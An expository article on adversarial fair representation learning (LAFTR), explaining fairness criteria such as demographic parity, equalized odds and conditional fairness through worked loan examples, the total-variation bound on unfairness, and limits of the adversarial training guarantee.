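# Adversarial fair representation learning (LAFTR) and its limits when attributes take many values

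## Fair representations and what it means to treat groups alike

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced LAFTR, a machine learning method that re-encodes data about people so that classifiers trained on the encoded data treat groups, such as men and women, alike. One neural network, the encoder, turns each person's record into a list of numbers, called the representation. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the person's group from those numbers, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

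The method suits a market in which one party holds the data and another makes the predictions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) takes an example of such a market from a 2010 newspaper report. A tracking network called x+1 sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences", and Capital One used a visitor's segment to choose which credit card to show. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups toward worse credit offers. Dwork and colleagues call the tracking network the data owner and the card company the vendor, and they make the owner responsible for fairness because they would rather not have to trust the vendor.

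Madras and colleagues distinguish two kinds of vendor that a data owner might face. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, while an adversarial vendor sets out to discriminate. The owner controls neither vendor's classifier and may not even know what the vendor will predict, so the owner can only change the data. If an adversarial vendor cannot separate the groups using the encoded data, an indifferent vendor cannot separate them by accident either. During training, an adversary network represents the adversarial vendor, and a classifier network represents the indifferent one and keeps the encoding useful for prediction.

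Deleting the column that records sex or race is not enough to keep a classifier from using that information. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of browsing history in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. In the United States, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female. One visit reveals little, but a classifier can predict gender well by combining many such signals from a browsing history. A classifier that would have used the deleted column will tend to infer it from the remaining columns.

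### Equal rates and equal errors

The sensitive attribute S is the group membership that should not affect decisions (Madras and colleagues write it A). Z is the representation. A downstream classifier g is any classifier trained later on Z. It predicts Ŷ = g(Z), where 1 is the positive outcome, such as approving a loan. Y is the true label, such as whether the applicant would repay.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to an imaginary lender, whose classifier produces these results:

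| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 72 approvals out of 80 | 40 approvals out of 50 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 10 approvals out of 20 | 10 approvals out of 50 |
| All applicants | 82 approvals out of 100 | 50 approvals out of 100 |

Demographic parity holds when the groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. The size of the violation is

$$\Delta DP = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)\right|$$

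which comes to 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 for this lender.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that demographic parity is seriously flawed for two reasons. First, it does not guarantee fairness. The lender could reach a gap of zero by approving 50 men who would repay and the 50 women who would default, which can happen unintentionally when the lender has little training data on one of the groups. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in their true rates. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 80% of the men and 50% of the women, for a gap of 0.30.

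Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead. It compares the groups separately among people with the same label, so that they have equal false positive rates (approvals among those who would default) and equal false negative rates (refusals among those who would repay). Madras and colleagues measure the violation by adding the two gaps:

$$\Delta EO = \left|FPR_{S=0} - FPR_{S=1}\right| + \left|FNR_{S=0} - FNR_{S=1}\right|$$

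The imaginary lender approves 50% of the men who would default and 20% of the women, and refuses 10% of the men who would repay and 20% of the women. ΔEO is therefore 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, compared with zero for the perfect predictor.

*Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) computes ΔEO differently, weighting each gap by how common its label is. Here 35% of applicants would default and 65% would repay, so the same lender's ΔEO is 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.17. The same classifier can therefore have a ΔEO of 0.40 in one paper and 0.17 in another.

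Equal opportunity relaxes equalized odds by keeping only one of the two comparisons, the one among people with the "advantaged" label. Hardt and colleagues take that label to be Y = 1, on the reasoning that people who would repay deserve an equal chance of a loan. Madras and colleagues use Y = 0 and remark that the choice depends on the domain. Their gap is

$$\Delta EOpp = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=0)\right|$$

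The choice matters a good deal for this lender, whose gap is 0.10 with Y = 1 and 0.30 with Y = 0.

Equalized odds and equal opportunity assume the recorded label is correct, but sometimes it is unreliable. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point to bail and parole, where the aim is to predict who will commit another crime but the data record only who was arrested. If police watch one group more closely, a classifier can have equal error rates across groups when measured against arrests but unequal rates when measured against actual crimes.

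### Comparing like with like

People might also want to hold fixed something other than the label, such as job level. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, imagine a woman who says that her consulting firm discriminates against her. She compares herself with the men in her own position, so she accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff and objects only to differences between men and women at the same level.

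Position here is the conditioning variable, F: a variable within whose values one compares the groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, speak of "legitimate" factors, and their example is to compare black and white defendants who have the same number of prior convictions. Xu and colleagues speak of fair variables and call the criterion conditional fairness. It holds when the groups receive positive predictions at equal rates within every value of F. Their measure of the violation averages the gaps, weighting each value by how common it is:

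$$\Delta CF = \sum_{f} P(F=f)\,\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, F=f) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, F=f)\right|$$

When F is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, constructed a loan example in which this measure and ΔDP disagree completely:

| Income level | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
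|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The lender approves half of the men and half of the women, so ΔDP is zero. But at every income level the lender approves women 20 percentage points less often, so ΔCF is 0.20. The overall rates match only because the women in the example earn more than the men, and the higher approval rate at the high income level exactly offsets the gap within each level. Whether the lender is discriminating still depends on the assumption, which Ghassemi and colleagues state, that men and women with the same income are equally qualified.

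The converse happened at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, its graduate division admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Yet Ritov and colleagues recount that a comparison within departments showed a small bias in favor of women, who tended to apply to departments that admitted few people. In one major listed in DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, Berkeley admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men, but only 108 women had applied, compared with 835 men.

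So a decision process can meet either criterion and fail the other. Conditional fairness therefore depends heavily on the choice of F, which no formula can determine. Putting a variable into F permits decisions to depend on it, and Ritov and colleagues warn that this can make the criterion meaningless. In their example, car insurers for decades charged more in mostly minority neighborhoods, citing a higher risk of accidents there. Zip code is a good proxy for race in a segregated city, so conditional fairness with zip code as F would allow this pricing. If F contained every column except S, any classifier that does not use S directly would pass, which brings back the failed remedy of deleting the S column.

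Demographic parity and equalized odds are both special cases of conditional fairness, as Ritov and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each observe. In the notation of probability, conditional fairness is the statement that Ŷ is independent of S given F, or

$$\hat{Y} \perp S \mid F$$

If F is empty, everyone falls into a single class with probability 1, so the sum in ΔCF has one term, ΔDP, which is 0.32 for the imaginary lender. If F is the label Y, the sum has two terms, one for the people who would default and one for the people who would repay. Equal approval rates among those who would repay also mean equal refusal rates among them, so the condition is exactly equalized odds. ΔCF is then the weighted version of ΔEO, which is 0.17 for the same lender.

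### More groups, or more places to compare them

Both S and F can take many values. Each value of S adds a group to compare, and the groups are compared separately at each value of F.

With five ethnic groups and no conditioning variable, there are ten pairs of groups to compare across the whole population. With two sexes and 50 occupations, there is only one pair, but it must be compared separately within each occupation, which makes 50 comparisons. A cell is all the people who share one value of S and one value of F (or of Y, when the label is the conditioning variable). The ethnic example has five cells and the occupational one has 100, some of which may be nearly empty. If the data include no women in an occupation, the sexes can't be compared there, and Ghassemi and colleagues define their criterion only over the values of F that occur in both groups.

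The number of values of S also grows quickly when S has to cover several protected categories at once. Barocas and colleagues note that one can always combine such categories into a single attribute with a value for each combination. Two sexes and five ethnic groups give ten values of S and 45 pairs of values. They add that combining categories this way does not capture intersectionality, the particular disadvantages that people in several protected categories may face.

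The usual ways of summarizing the gaps in one number also differ. With more than two groups, the formula for ΔDP no longer applies as written. Ritov and colleagues' relaxed criterion takes the largest difference between any two groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. ΔCF averages the gaps over the values of F, weighted by how common each value is, so severe unfairness in a rare occupation can have little effect on it. An occupation that employs 1% of people and has a gap of 0.50 adds only 0.005.

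Madras and colleagues built LAFTR for a binary S, and Xu and colleagues also take S to be binary. Xu and colleagues report that their own method does especially well against earlier ones as the number of values of F increases, but this is not evidence about how LAFTR performs when S has ten values, such as ten ethnic groups.

### A limit on what any vendor can do

Each of these gaps describes one particular classifier. A data owner needs to know about every classifier that a vendor might build, and for that the natural quantity is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of Z in the two groups, and Z takes finitely many values, then

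$$TV(P_0, P_1) = \max_{E}\left|P_0(E) - P_1(E)\right| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\left|P_0(z) - P_1(z)\right|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when one can always tell them apart.

Suppose the representation is a single digit, and the encoder assigns a 1 to 70% of men and 40% of women, and a 0 to everyone else. The total variation distance between the two groups is ½ × (|0.70 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.60|) = 0.30. A vendor who sees only this digit can approve everyone, no one, only people with a 1, or only people with a 0. The first two rules give a ΔDP of 0, and the other two give 0.30. Choosing among the rules at random cannot produce a larger gap. Even if the vendor tries to discriminate, ΔDP cannot exceed the total variation distance, and the same holds for longer representations.

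When the distance is zero, the guarantee is complete. Ritov and colleagues point out that parity is preserved under any further processing, so if Z satisfies it, everything computed from Z alone does too. But the limit no longer applies to a vendor who can match the encoded records with another database. The owner also has to estimate the distance with a model, and Chouldechova and Roth warn that downstream users may recover the sensitive attribute if their models are more powerful than the ones the owner used to hide it.

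Requiring a distance of zero can also reduce accuracy. For the imaginary lender, perfect prediction has a ΔDP of 0.30, so any representation that allows perfect prediction must keep the groups at least 0.30 apart. Equalized odds avoids this conflict because it considers only the distances between men and women with the same label.

Researchers were learning such representations from data before LAFTR. Dwork and colleagues assumed that someone would supply a measure of how similar any two people are. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, dropped that assumption. Their method describes each person by a set of probabilities over "prototypes", which work like cluster centers. Training brings the two groups' average probabilities closer together while preserving as much other information as possible. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with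 an Adversary*, replaced the prototypes with neural networks and added an adversary. They aimed for demographic parity between two groups, and in their hospital data they reduced race to a yes-or-no variable called "isCaucasian". Madras and colleagues kept their general design but gave the adversary a different objective for each fairness criterion.

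## Training an encoder against an adversary for demographic parity

For demographic parity, Madras and colleagues chose the adversary's objective so they could prove that the best adversary's score is an upper limit on ΔDP for every classifier a vendor could build on the representation.

### Four networks and one objective

| Network | Receives | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder f | A person's record X and, optionally, S | The representation Z |
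| Classifier g | Z | A prediction of the label Y |
| Decoder k (optional) | Z and S | A reconstruction of X |
| Adversary h | Z | A prediction of S |

The encoder receives S, even though its purpose is to hide S, because a network often needs S to remove traces of it from the other columns. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives a small artificial example, using a single predictor instead of an encoder. Each record holds a sensitive attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u, which averages one unit higher when r is 1. An ordinary logistic regression gave r and u weights of about 0.7 each. After training against an adversary, the model had a weight of 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r, so it was using u − r, which has the same distribution in both groups.

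The decoder receives S for a related reason. If it received only Z, as Edwards and Storkey's decoder did, an accurate reconstruction of X would require Z to carry whatever S reveals about X. Because LAFTR's decoder receives S separately, Z can leave that information out.

A single objective combines the three tasks:

$$\min_{f,g,k}\ \max_{h}\quad \alpha L_C + \beta L_{Dec} + \gamma L_{Adv}$$

L_C is the classifier's loss, L_Dec is the reconstruction error, and L_Adv is the adversary's score, which rises as h predicts S better. Training adjusts the adversary to raise the total and the other three networks to lower it. Some accounts put a minus sign before the last term. The slides for the conference talk, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferrable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), do this because their L_Adv stands for the adversary's errors.

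The weights α, β and γ set the balance between useful predictions, faithful reconstruction and fairness, respectively. At least one of α and β must be positive, or the encoder could output the same numbers for everybody, which would hide S perfectly but carry no useful information. With α positive and β zero, training rewards the encoder only for keeping information that helps predict Y. That suits an owner who knows what the vendor will predict. For an owner who doesn't know, Madras and colleagues set β to 1, since otherwise the adversary would remove all information irrelevant to Y, including information that a vendor with another task might need. They found that setting α to zero then worked better in practice.

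Raising γ makes the model fairer but less accurate. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state that under full demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true outcome rates. For the imaginary lender, 80% of men and 50% of women would repay, so the sum is at least 0.30. The lender could reach this minimum by approving exactly the women who would repay and, out of every 100 men, only 50 of the 80 who would. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), which applies adversarial training to insurance prices, warns that parity often reduces accuracy by an unacceptable amount in practice.

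### Training and freezing the encoder

The networks train in alternating steps on small batches of records. First the encoder, classifier and decoder take one gradient step to lower the objective while the adversary stays fixed. Then the adversary takes one step to raise it while the others stay fixed. Madras and colleagues used batches of 64 records, the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, and 1,000 passes through the data.

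The encoder, classifier and adversary were small networks, each with a single hidden layer. The experiments used the Adult dataset of US census records and the Heritage Health dataset of insurance claims and physicians' records.

| Setting | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each hidden layer | 8 | 20 |
| Numbers in Z | 8 | 20 |
| α (classification) | 1 | 0 |
| β (reconstruction) | 0 | 1 |
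| γ (adversary) | 0.1 to 4 | 1 |

Anyone trying to reproduce the work will find two different losses given for the classifier. The main text gives cross-entropy, reporting that other losses made training unstable, but the appendix gives absolute error.

Alternating single steps is a shortcut, because the objective requires the best possible adversary at every moment. Meeting that requirement would mean retraining the adversary to completion after each change to the encoder, which Edwards and Storkey call unrealistic. They admit that alternating steps have no formal guarantee of convergence. They also note that the encoder's gradients become weak if the adversary is too good and uninformative if it is too poor. To keep the two balanced, they tried skipping the adversary's update whenever the adversary's accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's update whenever that accuracy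 fell below one such as 60%, which sometimes improved the results.

A common alternative to alternating updates is a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass, so the same backward pass trains the adversary to lower its loss and the encoder to raise it. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses such a layer to remove demographic information from a language model's internal representation.

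After training, the owner keeps only the encoder and freezes its weights. To simulate a vendor indifferent to fairness, Madras and colleagues encoded data from people who were not in the encoder's training set, then trained an ordinary classifier on the results with no fairness term in its loss. The classifier had one hidden layer, half as wide as Z. They measured its accuracy and fairness on a separate set of people.

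On Adult, they saved a copy of the encoder every 50 passes, trained seven classifiers on each copy, and kept the copy with the lowest median sum of error and unfairness on validation data. An owner can choose an encoder this way only for a known prediction task, and a real owner might not know the task in advance.

### How the adversary scores

For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

$$L_{Adv}^{DP}(h) = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,S_i=0}\left|h(Z_i)-0\right| + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,S_i=1}\left|h(Z_i)-1\right|\right)$$

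where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The part in parentheses is the group-normalized L1 loss, which takes the average absolute error in each group and adds the two averages. When h outputs only 0 or 1, each average is just the share of that group that the adversary gets wrong. An adversary that is always right scores 1. One that ignores Z and predicts the same group for everyone is wrong about one whole group and right about the other, so it scores 0.

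Averaging within each group keeps the larger group from dominating the adversary's score. Suppose a dataset has 950 men and 50 women. An adversary that always predicts "man" is right 95% of the time without using the representation at all, and its group-normalized score is 0. An adversary that correctly identifies 40 of the women but mistakes 60 of the men for women has a lower overall accuracy, 93%, but a higher score, 1 − (60/950 + 10/50) ≈ 0.74. A vendor who refused loans to everyone this second adversary labels a woman would refuse 80% of women and 6% of men.

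Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, write the score in terms of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the adversary's accuracy in the two groups:

$$L_{Adv}^{DP}(h) = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

A balanced accuracy of 50% is a score of 0, and 65% is a score of 0.30.

### Why the best score limits every classifier

Madras and colleagues prove their theorem by turning any classifier into an adversary. Write P₀ and P₁ for probabilities within the two groups, and suppose first that the classifier g gives the positive outcome to group 0 at least as often as to group 1. Then

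$$\Delta DP(g) = P_0(g=1) - P_1(g=1)$$

Everyone in group 1 gets either a positive or a negative prediction, so P₁(g=1) equals 1 − P₁(g=0). Substituting gives

$$\Delta DP(g) = P_0(g=1) + P_1(g=0) - 1$$

An adversary can output the opposite of the classifier, h = 1 − g, predicting group 0 for everyone the classifier approves and group 1 for everyone else. Its accuracy is P₀(g=1) in group 0 and P₁(g=0) in group 1, and its score is the sum of those accuracies minus 1, which equals ΔDP(g). If the classifier favors group 1 instead, the adversary uses h = g, and the same calculation applies with the groups exchanged.

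So for every classifier on Z there is an adversary on Z whose score equals that classifier's ΔDP. The best adversary, h*, scores at least as high as any other, and therefore

$$L_{Adv}^{DP}(h^*) \geq \Delta DP(g) \quad \text{for every } g$$

The imaginary lender approves 82% of men and 50% of women. An adversary that predicts "man" for each approval and "woman" for each refusal correctly identifies 82% of the men and 50% of the women. Its score is 0.82 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.32, which equals the lender's ΔDP. If the best adversary on some representation scores only 0.10, then no lender using that representation alone can have a gap of 0.32.

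The best score is also equal to the total variation distance between the groups' representations. To see this, rewrite the score of any adversary that outputs 0 or 1:

$$L_{Adv}^{DP}(h) = P_0(h=0) + P_1(h=1) - 1 = P_1(h=1) - P_0(h=1)$$

Let E be the set of representations for which h outputs 1. The score is then P₁(E) − P₀(E), and choosing an adversary amounts to choosing E. The highest score is therefore the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of any one event, which is by definition the total variation distance. (The definition uses an absolute value, but replacing E by its complement reverses the sign of the difference, so the maximum is the same.) The score is highest when E contains exactly those z that are at least as likely in group 1 as in group 0. The best adversary therefore predicts the group in which z is more likely.

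In the earlier single-digit example, where 70% of men and 40% of women get a 1, the best adversary predicts "man" for a 1 and "woman" for a 0. It correctly classifies 70% of men and 60% of women, so its score is 0.30, which equals the total variation distance.

No tighter bound is possible without restricting the vendor. The best adversary is a yes-or-no rule on Z, so a malicious vendor could use that rule to make decisions, and its decisions would have a ΔDP equal to the bound.

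Edwards and Storkey had already proved a similar result. If a classifier belongs to the same family as the adversaries, its gap cannot exceed what the best adversary in that family would find. But they trained their adversary on a different quantity, cross-entropy, and Madras and colleagues argue that this can go wrong when one group is much larger than the other.

### The trouble with cross-entropy

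Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training a network that outputs probabilities. It is the average of −log p over everybody, where p is the probability the network gives to a person's true group. A small group has little weight in that average. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* uses cross-entropy for its adversary.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the problem with a representation that is a single digit and a sensitive attribute that only 5% of people have:

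| | S = 0 | S = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

An adversary minimizes cross-entropy by outputting the true probability that S is 1 for each value of Z. This is 0.03/0.95, or about 0.03, among people with Z = 0, and 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 among people with Z = 1. Both values are below the 0.5 threshold used to turn probabilities into predictions, so the adversary predicts S = 0 for everyone. It is right about all of group 0 and none of group 1, which gives a score of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. An owner relying on these predictions would conclude that the representation is perfectly fair.

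An adversary that maximizes the group-normalized score instead predicts S = 1 whenever Z = 1. It is right about 0.92/0.95 = 96.8% of group 0 and 0.02/0.05 = 40% of group 1, for a score of

$$\frac{0.92}{0.95} + \frac{0.02}{0.05} - 1 \approx 0.368$$

A vendor who approved only people with Z = 1 would approve 40% of group 1 and about 3% of group 0, a gap of 0.368.

The score of zero comes from the threshold, so the example is weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it first appears. During training, the encoder's gradients come from the adversary's probabilities, 0.03 and 0.40, which differ. Putting these probabilities directly into the group-normalized score gives 0.136, which is too low but not zero. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the best cross-entropy adversary does no better than it would by ignoring its input, then that input is independent of S. A perfectly fair representation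 is therefore the same under both losses.

The two objectives differ in how heavily they penalize an imperfect representation. In the example, the adversary's lowest possible cross-entropy is about 0.167, and an adversary that ignored Z would have a cross-entropy of 0.199. (The paper prints the first figure as −0.051, which must be an error, since cross-entropy cannot be negative here.) The encoder could therefore raise the adversary's loss by only 0.032 if it removed all information about S. If the two groups were equal in size and had the same distributions of Z as before, it could raise the loss by 0.115. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes the same unfairness more than three times as heavily when the groups are equal in size, while the group-normalized score is 0.368 in both cases.

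Most of the benefit comes from averaging within groups, not from absolute error. Without the averaging, an absolute-error adversary would do worse than cross-entropy here, because its best output is 0 for everyone, even before any threshold. With the averaging, cross-entropy would also work in this example, because its best outputs, 0.38 for Z = 0 and 0.93 for Z = 1, would fall on opposite sides of the threshold. On Adult, Madras and colleagues found that their loss tended to give a better trade-off than cross-entropy at low levels of unfairness.

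### Predictions between 0 and 1

The proof concerns classifiers and adversaries that output only 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs outputs that change smoothly. In training, both networks therefore output numbers between 0 and 1, which Madras and colleagues interpret as probabilities. An adversary output of 0.7 means that it predicts S = 1 with probability 0.7 and S = 0 otherwise. The absolute error |h(Z) − S| is then the probability of a wrong prediction, so the same formula gives the expected score. The theorem still holds for these outputs, and so also covers vendors who decide partly at random.

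Allowing outputs between 0 and 1 does not change the best possible score. For each value of Z, the score is linear in h(Z), so either 0 or 1 scores at least as well as any value in between.

But the difference can be large for an adversary that is still learning. If it outputs 0.51 for every woman and 0.49 for every man, its score is 0.51 + 0.51 − 1 = 0.02, which looks like near-perfect fairness. Yet thresholding the same outputs at 0.5 would predict sex perfectly, for a score of 1. With enough training, the adversary would move its outputs toward 0 and 1, but LAFTR's adversary gets only one step per batch against an encoder that keeps changing. A low score during training is therefore weak evidence that the representation is fair. A better check is to freeze the encoder and train a new adversary from scratch.

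Absolute error can also slow the adversary's learning. Networks of this kind usually end in a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the adversary outputs 0.99 for someone whose S is 0. With absolute error, the gradient at the input of the sigmoid is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. With cross-entropy it is 0.99, so an adversary trained with absolute error learns about a hundred times more slowly from such confident mistakes. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that absolute error can be difficult to optimize with gradients and that other losses might be suitable. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023), a thesis by one of LAFTR's designers, repeats the point. The group-normalized L1 loss therefore gives a score that matches the theorem but possibly a weaker adversary.

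### Why the adversary receives Z and not the prediction

Zhang and colleagues published a different adversarial method in the same year. They train one predictor, with no separate representation to hand on, and their adversary receives only the predictor's output. The predictor's weights W follow the gradient

$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \lambda \nabla_W L_A$$

where L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss and λ is an adjustable weight. The middle term removes the part of the predictor's step that runs along the adversary's gradient, so that a step toward better predictions does not also make S easier to predict. The last term actively makes S harder to predict. The adversary can be simple even when the predictor is complicated, because its input is so small.

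Giving the adversary only the classifier's predictions may be enough for a company that makes its own decisions, but it is not enough for a data owner who sells the representation. Suppose the representation Z has two digits. The first records whether a person has paid past bills on time, which is equally common among men and women. The second is 1 for women and 0 for men. A classifier that uses only the first digit has a ΔDP of zero. An adversary that receives only its predictions also scores zero, so training has nothing to correct. But a vendor who buys the representation can use the second digit to separate men from women perfectly, and an adversary that received Z would have scored 1 for the same reason.

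The adversary in Madras and colleagues' proof needs only the classifier's prediction, and its score is exactly ΔDP(g). No adversary that receives only yes-or-no predictions can score higher. They conclude that training against the best such adversary is equivalent to adding ΔDP(g) to the loss as a penalty, which researchers had done before without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues' adversary receives slightly more information, the predictor's probabilities before any threshold, but its guarantee still covers only that one predictor.

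Giving the adversary Z instead of g(Z) can only raise its best score, since it can compute g(Z) from Z. A higher score means a larger penalty on the encoder, and making that penalty small limits how far any classifier on Z can depart from demographic parity. Madras and colleagues compared the two kinds of adversary on prediction tasks the encoder had not been trained for, and the one with access to Z generally led to fairer classifiers.

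Parikh and colleagues point out that a representation independent of S is sufficient for demographic parity but not necessary, so requiring parity in Z can be stricter than a vendor's decisions need. The vendor who uses only the first of the two digits already treats men and women alike, even though Z reveals everyone's sex. An owner who cannot supervise vendors must still impose the stricter requirement to guard against all of them, including those who would never have used the second digit.

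### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies to two groups. Its proof turns a yes-or-no decision into a prediction of S, which works because S also has only two values. Data with more than two groups need a different loss.

The theorem also assumes the best possible adversary, whereas training produces a particular small network. The best adversary's score is an upper limit on unfairness, but any other adversary's score is only a lower limit on the best one's. If a network with eight hidden units scores 0.05, the total variation distance is at least 0.05 and could be 0.60. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) gives two reasons why a trained adversary can score far below the best one. Alternating gradient steps may never reach the best adversary even within the chosen family of networks, and a vendor may use a model from outside that family.

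Balunović and colleagues demonstrated the first problem on artificial data where a perfect solution exists. Each person is a point in the plane. Group 0 forms two clusters above the horizontal axis, and group 1 forms two clusters below it at matching distances. The label is 1 when a point's two coordinates have the same sign. An encoder that reverses the signs of both coordinates for group 1 only makes the two groups' distributions identical, and a classifier can still predict the label almost perfectly from the first coordinate. Balunović and colleagues ran adversarial training on these data with 100 random seeds. The results varied widely, and training rarely hid the group completely. Since the data allowed both fairness and accuracy, the failure lay with the training procedure.

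*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) likewise notes that an adversary of limited capacity can enforce parity only approximately. Parikh and colleagues tested several methods of removing group information, including adversarial training on chest X-rays, and none removed it completely. They trained new models to predict the group from each representation and measured how often a model ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The representations that hid the group best still gave values of 0.52 to 0.58.

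An owner also can't compute the best adversary's score directly. The best adversary compares how likely each representation is in the two groups, and Jovanović and colleagues point out that these likelihoods are intractable for an ordinary neural encoder. Their method restricts the encoder to a finite list of outputs. The owner can then count how many members of each group receive each output and calculate a limit on the best adversary's score that holds with high probability.

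Finally, the theorem applies to the true distribution of people, but the owner has only a sample. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, warn that a bound estimated from training data can be too low, because the encoder may have overfitted to the people in that sample. They set some data aside, train a separate adversary after the encoder is finished, and use the reserved data to put a confidence limit on the worst gap. If the limit is too high, their procedure returns no encoder. This deals with sampling error but still relies on the separate adversary being close to the best one.

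Even an exact guarantee applies only to the population that the owner studied. If Z still carries information about Y, a change in how common the label is within one group also changes that group's distribution of Z. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data in which both groups had equal rates of positive labels, using normalizing flows instead of an adversary, and obtained a ΔDP of 0.02. When they removed 75% of the positive cases from one group in the test data, without changing the encoders, ΔDP rose to 0.19.

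## Giving the adversary the label: equalized odds and equal opportunity

An adversary trained for demographic parity penalizes the encoder even when the representation is perfectly accurate. If Z were a single digit that correctly recorded whether each of the imaginary lender's applicants would repay, that adversary would score 0.30, the difference between the two groups' repayment rates. Equalized odds allows this representation. To match that criterion, Madras and colleagues changed the score to compare men with women only when they have the same label.

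### Four cells instead of two groups

Two groups and two labels make four cells. The new score takes the adversary's average absolute error in each cell and subtracts all four averages from 2:

$$L_{Adv}^{EO}(h) = 2 - \sum_{s\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\ \frac{1}{n_{s,y}}\sum_{i:\,S_i=s,\,Y_i=y}\left|h(Z_i,Y_i)-s\right|$$

Here n_{s,y} is the number of people in group s with label y, and the adversary h takes two inputs, the representation and the true label. The formula is the sum of two demographic parity scores, one for people who would default and one for people who would repay. An adversary that is always right scores 2, and one that predicts the same group for everyone scores 0.

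Averaging within cells matters because the label reveals something about a person's group. Suppose an adversary ignores Z and predicts "man" for everyone who would repay and "woman" for everyone who would default. It is right about 130 of the lender's 200 applicants. If the score averaged errors only within each sex, this adversary would get 0.30, and no change to the encoder could lower it. Averaging within the four cells gives it 0, because for each label it is right about one sex and wrong about the other. The encoder is then penalized only for what Z reveals about sex beyond what the label already reveals.

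The drawback is that a small cell has a large influence. In the Adult census data, the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2020) reports that 67% of the people are men, and that 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than that. High-earning women make up less than 4% of the data and low-earning men about 46%, so each high-earning woman has roughly 13 times the weight of each low-earning man. A random batch of 64 records contains two or three high-earning women on average, and about one batch in eleven contains none.

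For equal opportunity, the score keeps only the cells of one label. With Madras and colleagues' choice of Y = 0, it is

$$L_{Adv}^{EOpp}(h) = 1 - \sum_{s\in\{0,1\}}\frac{1}{n_{s,0}}\sum_{i:\,S_i=s,\,Y_i=0}\left|h(Z_i,Y_i)-s\right|$$

People who would repay (Y = 1) no longer affect the adversary's score. The encoder could output 0 for everyone who would default, 1 for men who would repay and 2 for women who would, and the adversary would still score 0. A vendor could then approve only the men who would repay. Hardt and colleagues' choice of Y = 1 would prevent this but leave people who would default unprotected in the same way.

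### The bound on ΔEO

The proof applies the demographic parity argument separately at each label. Write P with subscript s and superscript y for probabilities within a cell. The part of the score that comes from people with label y is

$$L^{y}(h) = P_0^{y}(h=0) + P_1^{y}(h=1) - 1$$

Take any classifier g. If g gives group 0 more positive predictions among people with label y, the adversary outputs 1 − g for those people, and otherwise it outputs g. In both cases

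$$L^{y}(h) = \left|P_0^{y}(g=1) - P_1^{y}(g=1)\right|$$

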